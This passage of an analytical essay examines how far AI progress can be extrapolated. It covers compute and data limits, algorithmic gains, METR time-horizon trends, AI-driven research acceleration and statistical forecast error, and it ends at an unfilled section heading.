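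Text is running short in a similar way. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is around 300 trillion tokens, or twenty times Llama 3's training set. A common rule is that developers should double the amount of text when they quadruple the compute. If compute quadruples every year, training sets would reach the size of that stock in a little over four years, around 2028. Developers can reuse text, add video, or train on material that models produce, but they can't repeat the gain from using the world's public text for the first time.

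A more recent example is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Popst suggests that the recent speed-up is temporary because companies at first used so little compute for reinforcement learning. If it starts at 1% of all compute and grows tenfold a year, it takes up all the compute after two years and can then grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario of this kind, in which the doubling time of METR's measure returns from about three and a half months to its earlier seven months by the end of 2026.

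There was no clear sign of the slowdown by September. The time horizon was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and a working week for GPT-6 Astra seven months later. If that week is 40 hours, the time horizon doubled about every four months. Both figures are uncertain, and METR added longer tasks between the two measurements, so the true pace could be noticeably slower or faster.

### Better algorithms that need more compute

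If growth in compute slows, better algorithms might make up the difference. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching the 2012 ImageNet winner took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. It also cites Grace's finding that in chess, Go, physics simulations and other older fields, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Grace recommended treating these figures as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

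*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a reason to doubt that algorithms can take over from compute. An earlier analysis estimated that the algorithmic gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Training small language models with and without the main innovations of those years showed that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Combined, they explain less than a 100-fold gain, which is under 1% of the earlier estimate.

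They found much of it by training transformers and the older word-by-word networks with increasing amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage grew as compute increased. Suppose, for example, that a new method is no better than the old one in a small experiment, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. After seven such increases, the advantage is a factor of 2⁷, or 128, but a researcher who tested the method only at the small scale would have seen no benefit.

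With effects of this kind included, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. Like that switch, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text helped mainly at large scale. The total also depends on the starting point, because every later method looks better when compared with one that scales badly. The split is approximate, since it is extrapolated from experiments much smaller than the largest models. Still, the results suggest that someone with a fixed, modest amount of compute has gained far less from ten years of research than the usual figures imply.

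This matters for any forecast that treats the two causes separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the conventional formula

C = A · T

where C is capability, T training compute and A the quality of the algorithms. Economists who use it infer A from whatever growth in C the growth in T leaves unexplained. In this formula, doubling A always doubles C. The paper considers the formula wrong, because past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large models, and contrasts it with an extreme case in which improvements in A count only as long as T is larger than A. In that case better algorithms can pile up unused until someone builds enough computing power to run them. The limit on spending would then slow both causes of progress together.

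### The Bio Anchors forecast

One well-known forecast has already gone wrong because of the rate at which algorithms improve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, used biological quantities, such as the number of operations a human brain performs, to estimate how much compute it would take to train an artificial general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that the date then came from little more than dividing the operations required by the speed at which the industry was gaining access to them.

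Better algorithms shorten the wait by reducing the number of operations required. Let N be the requirement with the algorithms of 2020, C the largest training run of that year, g the yearly growth in compute and *a* the yearly gain from algorithms. Then

years to wait = log₁₀(N / C) / (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ a)

Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years, which corresponds to an *a* of about 1.3. Todd later estimated *a* at 3. As an illustration, suppose N is 10³⁴ operations, the starting point is GPT-3's 10²³, and compute doubles every year. The forecast date is then 2046 (26.5 years away) if *a* is 1.3, and 2034 (14 years away) if *a* is 3. If compute instead grows fourfold a year, the same correction moves the date by only five years, from 2035 to 2030, because algorithmic progress then makes up a smaller share of total progress.

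Astral Codex Ten considers the premises of Bio Anchors impressively correct but its forecast date about twenty years too late, and attributes the error to one badly estimated parameter in otherwise careful work. The judgement about the date is itself partly a forecast, since it compares Cotra's date with what people now expect.

A reader replying on Astral Codex Ten suggests a less comfortable explanation, that social pressure may have largely settled Cotra's date in advance, without any intention to deceive. If she had used a faster rate for algorithmic progress, she might have changed another parameter to keep the conclusion sounding reasonable. The reader does not know which explanation is right, and the published numbers alone are not enough to tell. But if social pressure did largely settle the date, correcting the parameter afterwards gives the method too much credit, because the method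 never really produced the date.

### Limits around 2030

Todd expects limits around 2030 because money, electricity, advanced chips and the supply of researchers all become hard to expand at the required speed. In the example above, if the cost of a run starts at $1 billion in 2026 and grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches $39 billion in 2030 and $98 billion in 2031.

The first of these limits looks less strict now than it did when Todd wrote. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that the base offering came to about $81 billion. That would pay for one such run every year until 2030, with some left over, but not for the 2031 run. Revenue could fund further growth. Anthropic's revenue has grown 300-fold since 2023, or nearly sevenfold a year, and a company whose revenue grows only 2.5-fold a year can increase its training budget at the same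 pace without borrowing. However, revenue also has to pay for research experiments and for running models for customers.

Electricity is harder to buy quickly, because a power station or a transmission line takes years to build. If a large run draws one gigawatt in 2026 and demand doubles every year, a large run will need 16 gigawatts in 2030 and 512 in 2035. The whole United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. Companies can postpone the problem by spreading a run over several sites, training for longer or using more efficient chips. But if demand doubles every year, even a fourfold improvement in efficiency delays the problem by only two years.

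Todd therefore seems right about the kind of limit that growth in inputs faces, but the timing is uncertain by some years. Fast growth could well last into the early 2030s, but it seems very unlikely to last until 2040.

Economists often assume that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires more and more research. AI companies have so far met this need largely by hiring. They cannot keep hiring at an increasing rate for fifteen years, so steady progress would require AI systems to do the additional research.

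### AI systems that speed up AI research

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and held about 15 interviews. METR's central estimate is that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, though the report, as quoted by Zvi, says METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

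According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, while stressing how uncertain that share is. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still direct the research, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely makes a fully independent contribution.

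Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this would mean for forecasts. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027*. They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, which is about what results from attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast. A speed-up that large was also five months ahead of their scenario.

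The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They based the forecast on several rough methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's judgement about which experiments to run gives July or September 2027, and extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 once they discard every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate.

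That last result deserves some caution, because only the futures that match were kept, and the model had given these a very low probability three months before. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what follows a speed-up. The group looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the remaining futures to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

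Other signs of acceleration are hard to convert into a rate. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output rose by less, because coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates from the code figure that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and some colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the gain from the newest model at up to twelvefold, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

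A faster researcher does not speed up progress by the same factor, because ideas need computing power to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

Here L is research labour, by people or AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. With K unchanged, Kwa's doubling of labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. A 1.7-fold speed-up needs 2.6 times the labour. Twelve times the labour would give an almost fourfold speed-up, well above METR's estimate.

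Tadepalli argues that K has probably changed. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more machines. If L and K grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. AI's share of the acceleration is then 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

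One could fairly credit AI with the whole effect, because the extra machines were worth buying only once researchers could use them. But this does not help a forecaster much, because if each gain in research labour needs a matching purchase of chips, the acceleration depends on the same budgets and power supplies that Todd expects to run into difficulty.

There are also doubts about the doubling itself. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's growth rates, 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the best recent ones, give a sense of how much a slow earlier pace could matter. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eleven months into METR's comparison period. A company that moved from the first rate to the second that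 month would have averaged 9.4 points a year over the period. Continuing at 14 would then look like a 1.5-fold acceleration, even if AI had not contributed.

This calculation applies rates from one index to a company measured on a different index, so it shows only that the change in training method could explain much of the effect. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

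Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* partly checks Anthropic's index. Todd expected a time horizon of around 40 hours based on Claude Mythos's score on the index, and METR's chart later showed about 16 hours. Neither number is reliable because the longest task in the tests took 30 hours, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if the index overstates the abilities of Anthropic's models.

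Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he acknowledged the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company does not seem to have exaggerated it publicly.

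METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for the next twelve months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Over fifteen years, the pace of progress depends on how far research labour can replace computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundred times as much labour with the same experimental compute speeds up software progress about thirteenfold, which would easily outweigh a slowdown in budgets. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the same increase in labour would soon produce algorithms too demanding for any existing computer, and progress would slow to the rate at which companies can build data centres.

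## How far ahead can a short record forecast?

The fifth premise of the fifteen-year argument is that fifteen years of data can support a forecast of similar length. Even if the causes of progress stay the same, a forecaster has to estimate the rate of progress from past data, and a short record gives only a rough estimate. Statistics can help test the premise, because a forecast's likely error depends predictably on the length of the record and on the forecast's lead time, which is how far it reaches beyond the last data point.

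### The two parts of a forecast error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out this error for technologies whose costs fall at a steady average rate. The same mathematics applies to anything that grows by a steady percentage. Let y(t) be the logarithm of the cost, or of some other measure of progress, in year t. Then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock that makes some years better than others. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the yearly noise. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so progress after an unusually good year continues from the improved level. Many forecasters instead fit a straight line and treat a good year as a brief departure from it, which makes the distant future look more certain than it is. Farmer and Lafond found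 that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

To make a forecast, they took the average of the last m yearly changes as the estimate of μ and projected it τ years ahead. The error of such a forecast has two parts:

1. Future shocks accumulate. Each has a variance of K², so τ independent shocks have a combined variance of τK². More past data cannot reduce this part.
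2. The estimated rate is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, and therefore its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m.

The two parts add up to K²(τ + τ²/m). The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, which adds a correction for short records. In units of the estimated yearly noise, the expected squared error is

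(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With fifteen yearly changes and a lead time of fifteen years, the first factor is 14/12 and the bracket is 15 + 15. Their product is 35, so the typical error is √35, or 5.9, times the yearly noise. The table gives this and some other cases.

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | Lead time in years (τ) | Expected squared error | Typical error | Typical error if shocks come in runs |
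|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 15 | 35 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 15 | 20 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 15 | 71 | 8.4 | 11 |

Lengthening the record from fifteen years to fifty lowers the error of a fifteen-year forecast only from 5.9 to 4.5. Even an endless record would leave an error of 3.9, because future shocks would remain. Future shocks and uncertainty about the true rate contribute equally to the expected squared error when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. The fifteen-year argument uses fifteen years of data to forecast fifteen years ahead, so half of its expected squared error comes from not knowing the true rate. For the same forecast from a seven-year record, which is about what METR has, that share is two-thirds.

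The last column allows for a pattern that Farmer and Lafond found in real data: good years tend to follow good years. They modelled this by letting a fixed fraction of each year's shock recur the following year, and a fraction of 0.63 best matched the observed errors. Each shock then eventually moves the level by 1.63 times its original size, and the squared errors roughly double at long lead times. The corrected formula is only approximate for short records.

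The average of m yearly changes is the last level minus the first, divided by m, because the levels in between cancel out. If a forecaster uses the levels of 2010 and 2025, any error in the 2010 baseline therefore carries over in full to the forecast for 2040. For the same reason, testing more models released between those dates does little to improve the estimated rate. Extra models reduce measurement error, but the rate itself varies from year to year, and only a longer record averages out that variation.

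### Forecasting 53 technologies

The formula is of little use unless real technologies behave like a random walk. Farmer and Lafond tested this by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next. They began with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the other 53, they used six years of data at a time, which gives five yearly changes, to forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

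The errors grew with lead time at about the rate the formula predicts once it allows for runs of good and bad years. Several of the trends had broken at some point, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting useless. Longer estimation windows gave better forecasts, up to sixteen yearly changes, the longest window the researchers could test on a good number of technologies.

These results support the fifth premise more than one might expect. A fifteen-year forecast from a fifteen-year record is not absurd if it has a range that reflects its uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond give the example of solar modules, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year. Using 33 yearly changes, they in effect forecast that the decline would continue, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

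Their data also suggest how wide the range for AI might be. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and for the fast ones the yearly noise was roughly three-quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI followed the same pattern, a forecast from fifteen yearly changes would predict fifteen years' worth of progress over the next fifteen years, with a typical error of about six years' worth (8.0 × 0.76). On these assumptions, there is about a 90% chance of at least half as much progress as in the last fifteen years.

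However, the chance that the next fifteen years will bring at least as much progress as the last fifteen is only 50%, because the central forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. Saying that they "will" bring as much treats the middle of the range as its lower limit. Greater confidence requires a separate reason to expect acceleration.

AI may well be harder to forecast than the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved over their whole record, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would. They report that leaving out various sets of data made little difference, but one of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, they also found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, although they had much less data for these.

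None of the 53 technologies improved as fast as METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, while the time horizon has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year since 2019. Costs also have a natural unit, such as dollars per watt, whereas AI has no measure that covers all fifteen years. Even so, Farmer and Lafond describe finding units that keep their meaning over time as a problem throughout technology forecasting.

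Some forecasters try to improve on time trends by basing their predictions on a cause of progress instead of the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, predicting the costs of 51 products and technologies from the total number of units produced so far. The forecasts were about as accurate as those from a simple time trend. For most products, production had grown exponentially, so it carried almost the same information as the date. Their formula shows that estimates of the effect of production become more precise when production grows unevenly.

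As with production, the record cannot show precisely how much ability depends on training compute, because compute has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2010 and ability has risen with it. If spending on training slowed, a forecast from compute would still be more useful than a time trend, since it would at least change in the right direction.

### Which years to include

The second part of the error formula concerns the estimated rate, which in METR's data depends on the period used to estimate it. In January 2026, METR published new time horizons based on 228 tasks, with separate doubling times for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. The longest horizon then was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 31 times as long, so reaching it would take five doublings.

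| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | From 320 minutes to a working month | Date reached | Doublings in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 2.7 years | July 2028 | 28 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 | 42 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 | 62 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date for a working month by a year and a half, which many planners could accept. Over fifteen years, it changes the forecast by 34 doublings, a factor of more than ten billion.

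METR's confidence intervals do not account for the choice of years. METR calculated the interval for the trend since 2023 by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them, always over the same years. It runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the doubling times from both of the other windows. Changing the tasks had a smaller effect. With METR's earlier task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131.

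The most recent measurements strongly influence any short trend and are also the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had by then nearly saturated even the enlarged set of tasks.

A rough calculation from two models shows how much the estimated doubling time can depend on the horizon of one of them. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was released 35 months later. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, the doubling time between the two was about 142 days. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A horizon of 5 hours would make the doubling time 171 days, and a horizon of 66 hours would make it 107 days. METR's trend lines are less sensitive to any single model because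 they use all the leading ones, but a line fitted to only two years of data includes few models.

Adding or removing the latest models can also change an estimate of acceleration. The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 put the recent speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times, while METR used the company's own index and got 1.9. According to Infobae, METR explained the difference by saying that it had included models Anthropic had not yet released.

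### What happened after January 2026

Later models give a first test of the three windows. The starting point, Opus 4.5's horizon, is now slightly lower because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives 4.9 hours (294 minutes) for Opus 4.5 instead of 320 minutes. The table projects this figure forward at each of the three doubling times.

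| Model | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 6 hours | 7 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 8 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 14 hours | 24 hours | 50 hours | a working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the shortest window came closest every time. The interval for Opus 4.6 includes nearly all the forecasts in the table, however, which weakens this evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had in May, when it added Mythos. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a later set with longer tasks, so it is not strictly comparable. But the forecast from the 2019 window was too low by a factor of almost three within ten months, which would be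 hard to explain by measurement error alone.

The same short window had looked much less trustworthy a year earlier. *METR time horizons now 10x year* recalls that METR's original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported the idea. Cotra also had to choose between the long-run trend and the recent pace when forecasting the longest time horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because the recent pace might be faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at about 40 hours, roughly GPT-6 Astra's horizon by September.

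Farmer and Lafond got the best results from the longest window, but their result holds when the average rate stays roughly constant. If reasoning models changed the rate in 2024, including earlier data biases the estimate toward the old rate. A short window avoids this bias but gives a poor estimate of the new rate. The period from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025 contains only two yearly changes, and the expected squared error in Farmer and Lafond's formula is infinite for three or fewer.

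A forecaster may reasonably use the recent trend to predict 2027, even though a short window gives a noisier estimate. For 2040, that estimate is too noisy, and a longer window mixes periods with different rates of progress.

Windows that start in 2023 or 2024 also need caution because part of their fast growth comes from the range between about 2 and 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy for models to cross. The speed-up is probably not just an artefact of this, however, because the three doublings from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra took about 100 days each and were all well above that range.

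### Exponential growth or an S-curve?

The forecasts so far assume exponential growth, and only the rate is in doubt. A short record also leaves the shape of the curve open. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts out exponential and later levels off:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the time horizon, L is its ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the turning point, when h reaches half the ceiling. Long before the turning point, h is approximately L·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. This exponential stays the same if the ceiling is twice as high and the turning point comes one doubling time later. It also stays the same if the ceiling is about a thousand times as high and the turning point comes ten doubling times later. Data from the early part therefore cannot determine the ceiling.

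METR chose not to fit S-curves partly because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. It had also seen no sign of growth slowing down, but the lack of a visible slowdown is weak evidence that none is near. Two doublings before its turning point, an S-curve is only 20% below the exponential curve it started on. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is too wide to reveal a 20% shortfall. At 89 days per doubling, the chart might show no clear slowdown until less than six months before the turning point.

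*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point by fitting the data directly. It compares four reasonable curves for how horizons grow over time, using METR's results on the 228 tasks. All four were about equally good at predicting results left out of the fit, but they gave very different forecasts for the future.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data favour a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. In the best fit, growth starts to slow on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. The curve's average squared distance from the data was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

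Much of this advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured the distance between the curve and the data. They minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithms of the horizons. Measuring in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300 to the total squared error, whereas giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 5 minutes would add less than 30. Their S-curve therefore mainly describes the models released since late 2024, a period when horizons in minutes rose almost in a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison unfair.

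Later models soon exceeded this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, and the best models around June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks in December 2025, although it was not among the 15 models. That measurement alone could not refute the curve. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and concludes that there was too little data.

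Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, left much less doubt that models had passed the ceiling. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the change raised GPT-5's result the most, by 55%, and raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to only about five hours. Marcus objected to METR's chart because success half the time is a low bar and the chart covers only software. Those objections concern what the chart measures, so they don't support a ceiling of a few hours on that same measure.

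### S-curves on top of each other

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress comes from two technologies that multiply each other's effect:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

In this formula, b is the base model's ability and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that do not reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the weights of b and r. Both b and r follow S-curves of their own. If the base model alone could manage 30-minute tasks and reasoning multiplied this by six, the horizon would be three hours. Even if the base model stops improving, the horizon keeps growing as long as the contribution of reasoning does.

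When fitted to METR's data, the curve for base models reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the curve for reasoning was projected to reach its own in early June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about the start of July 2026 and then levelled off. Together, two technologies whose gains each level off could therefore have produced what looked like steady exponential growth.

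They also proved a simplified version of this result. If several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points are multiplied together, growth begins exponentially, slows as each curve passes its turning point, and stops after the last. With three such curves of equal steepness, the growth rate falls from three units to two, one, and then zero. Growth can only slow in this simple version, whereas METR's doubling times shortened after 2024. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because it includes reasoning only from that year.

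The predicted levelling-off had not appeared by September 2026. Extending METR's long-run trend from Opus 4.5 gives a time horizon of about 14 hours for that month, and the combined S-curve should have given a lower figure, but GPT-6 Astra reached a working week. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, still showed exponential growth in some abilities.

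This counts against the model's dates more than its structure. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no further breakthrough arrived, and someone could now add a third S-curve for whatever drove progress in 2026. But a model can fit any record if it gains a new curve whenever the old ones fail, and its forecast then depends entirely on when the next curve is due. The existing two curves already use six adjustable numbers to describe the growth of 15 models. Lafond and colleagues warn that even a second adjustable number often makes forecasts from short series worse.

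Ge and colleagues argued, correctly, that the evidence for continued exponential growth was fragile. They were not trying to make a forecast of their own. METR's data in early 2026 fitted a plateau within months about as well as it fitted years of further growth. Growth continued and the exponential forecast did better, but the data up to then could not have shown that it would.

### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

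Every time horizon also depends on how long people need for each task, and METR treats these human times as exact. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and doubling times without this assumption. The new analysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody completed, whose length METR had to estimate.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

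If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up, but its slope stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the doubling time.

ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, that METR may have timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks. Nobody outside METR can check this yet, but ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to do so. If the people who did the longest tasks work twice as fast as those who did the short ones, programmers as skilled as the short-task group would need twice the recorded time for the long tasks. The newest models' horizons would then be one doubling longer than reported, so the roughly 13 doublings since 2019 would become 14, making growth about 8% faster.

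When METR introduced the measure, it used the difference between level and rate to defend extrapolation. According to *METR measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, a summary of the original paper, even a tenfold error in the horizons would shift the date an ability arrives by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, and each took about seven months. At 89 days per doubling, the same error would shift the date by only ten months.

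This is a good defence of forecasts a few years ahead. Over longer periods, a small error in the rate matters more than a large error in the level. At 196 days per doubling, fifteen years contain 28 doublings, so a 10% error in the rate changes the total by almost three doublings, or a factor of about seven. That is three times the 2.3-fold error in the horizons. The summary gives a much wider range for the rate, from one to four doublings a year, or 15 to 60 over fifteen years. Even 15 doublings would turn Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon into about 80 years of full-time work.

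## How earlier extrapolations of AI progress turned out

Farmer and Lafond could check their method against 6,391 cost forecasts. Far fewer forecasts of AI progress are precise enough to check, and most of those are based on judgement rather than a measured trend. There are still enough to show where forecasters tended to go wrong.

### Hanson's century

In 2012 the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that AI had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the probabilistic methods Hanson knew best. A few other veterans at the same conference roughly agreed, and they had not noticed any acceleration. If a fraction f of the distance took twenty years and the pace stays the same, then

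years to go = 20 × (1 − f) / f

That gives 180 years if f is 10% and 380 years if it is 5%. Hanson concluded that there was probably at least a century to go.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. Claire Cardie thought natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years, which leaves 80 years at the same rate. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1%, which leaves about two thousand years. Among specialists in constraint problems, such as scheduling, two thought machines had reached or passed human level twenty years earlier, while a third thought twenty years of progress had covered 10% of the distance. The answers evidently depended a great deal on what each person took "human level" to mean.

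The assumption of a steady pace was the larger error. Three of the experts Hanson asked in 2015 and 2016 had noticed an acceleration over the previous two to five years, which puts its start between about 2011 and 2013, just as Hanson was extrapolating the older rate. Most of the century covered by the forecast is still to come, but the forecast was much too slow for language. Ten years after Hanson wrote, ChatGPT was writing school essays and answering open-ended questions.

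### Tasks AI can partly do and tasks it cannot do at all

Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it twenty years before, so that nobody could pick out the successes afterwards. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves out any ability that was not yet a field. Erdil considers such gaps the main weakness of extrapolating from what AI can do. He thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, because there is a trend to extend. When AI cannot do a task at all, forecasters have no trend to extend and tend to imagine the systems they know with better scores.

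*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* gives the example of someone looking at benchmark scores in 2013, who might have estimated speech recognition scores for 2015 but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

Erdil's own examples come from economics. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. A deep network had won the ImageNet contest the year before without such rules. In the late 2010s, the popular book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. This description fit the image classifiers and recommendation systems of the time. It is also technically right for language models, which predict one token at a time, but it gave readers little reason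 to expect programs that write software.

AI's abilities grew faster than either view predicted. Ng's 2016 list of what AI could do, which did not include programming or mathematics, described AI at the time and was not a forecast. It would have been a mistake to assume that later systems would have the same limits.

A later example shows how the same error can enter a calculation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of tasks, 23% of those would be worth automating, and each automated task would become 17.6% more productive:

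0.20 × 0.23 × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

If AI learns to do tasks it cannot do today, the first number grows. Raising it from 20% to 60% would triple the estimate. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for slightly better language models and far too low for the AI of 2034, though nobody can check that yet.

Erdil prefers to start from how hard a task is for a brain, but that method has little track record. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, which is still three years away. The Bio Anchors forecast, also based on the brain, now looks about twenty years too late.

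### What AI researchers expected

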